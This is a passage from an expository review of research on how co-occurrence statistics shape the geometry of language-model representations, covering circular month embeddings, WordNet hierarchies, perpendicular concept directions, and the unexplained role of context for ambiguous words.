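P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M_ij is therefore 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance predicts. The main directions among the vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, so regularities in M also appear in the geometry.

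In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assumed that M's entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. The two strongest eigenvectors complete one cycle per year, so they place month number m at an angle of 30° × m on a circle. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so they should form an open curve. Both shapes appear in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

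The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, provided the vectors had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had words. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more with "December" than with "August", and enough such words indirectly determine the order of the months.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) makes a similar assumption about WordNet's hierarchy of categories: M is positive and falls as the number of links between two words grows. It proves that, for a symmetrical tree in which every category has two subcategories, the leading eigenvectors separate the broadest categories first, then progressively finer ones.

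Their example has seven words: "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". They fitted the curve M = 1.967 e^(−1.235d) to pairs of words d links apart. With these values, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.5, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next eigenvalue is 2.7, and its eigenvector separates plants from animals. The next two are both 1.8, and their eigenvectors separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

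Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of such trees with 15 words each. In word vectors computed from Wikipedia-style co-occurrence counts, the leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. The same was true of the fixed output vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score each possible next word. This plausibly explains why Limisiewicz and Mareček could read WordNet distances from BERT so well, since that task depends mostly on the word itself.

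### Perpendicular directions for concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) offered an earlier explanation of hierarchies, based on what a model needs to do. They argued that switching from "bird" to "fish" should leave the probability of an animal unchanged, so the vector for a concept like "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. They tested this on Gemma's output vectors with 957 WordNet concepts and found the predicted right angles.

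Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from their fitted curve without appealing to any function the angles might serve. Two critical posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

A small calculation shows how that could happen. Take four unrelated words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, call all four a "category", and call the first two a "subcategory". If a concept's vector is the average of its members, then

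category = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), subcategory = (½, ½, 0, 0)

The refinement is the difference, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the category vector is 0. Any nested sets of words would pass this test, even meaningless ones. If the category instead consisted of four other words, the cosine would be −0.58. Nava and Wyart compared true parents with shuffled ones, but that comparison can't answer the objection, because a nonsense hierarchy would also score better than its shuffled version. Park and colleagues estimated their vectors in a more elaborate way than plain averaging, so this calculation doesn't refute their results, but it does make right angles alone weak evidence of a hierarchy.

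The resemblance to parse trees is also only partial. In a Pythagorean embedding, every link is perpendicular to every other link. Park and colleagues' refinements are perpendicular to the concepts above them, while two sister concepts can point in opposite directions, as plants and animals do in Nava and Wyart's first split. The distances differ as well. If dot products equal M, the squared distance between two words is 2M(0) − 2M(d):

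| Links between the words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the fitted curve | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Pythagorean embedding with the same first step | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

The curve levels off almost at once, like the RBF distance that White and colleagues tried. The step from "organism" to "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird" meet at about 111° instead of 90°. (Park and colleagues' right angles concern vectors for whole categories, which is why the two results don't conflict.)

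A bird is an animal in every sentence, so training can store that relation once in the word vectors. But each sentence has its own parse tree, which the layers have to compute from starting vectors that contain no information about the neighbouring words. Co-occurrence statistics for pairs of words therefore can't explain the structural probe's results by themselves.

### The missing account of context

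All these derivations about meaning concern fixed vectors, one for each word or, in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's case, one for each whole context. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their vocabulary, and they identify as an open problem how language models use context to represent such words.

Hierarchies also appear in the middle layers of language models, where vectors depend on context. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Ito and colleagues fitted linear maps from the vector of an item such as "Tokyo" to that of the category above it, "Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting directions identified the right category 75% of the time. Subtracting the direction for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Germany" should make the model rate "Germany" as the more likely answer, and such swaps worked 56% of the time.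 Random directions almost never worked. But most of these items were names with one obvious meaning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model chooses between senses.

The closest thing to evidence about that choice is an example from Karkada and colleagues. "May" is both a month and a verb, and they left it out when they drew the circle of months from word vectors. When they gave a language model a prompt that made clear "May" was the month, the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from one layer to the next. They have no theory of why this happens. For "bark", such a theory would have to explain how attention uses "oak" to strengthen one part of a mixed vector and weaken the other, and why sentences on topics as different as firewood and forests end up in the same region.
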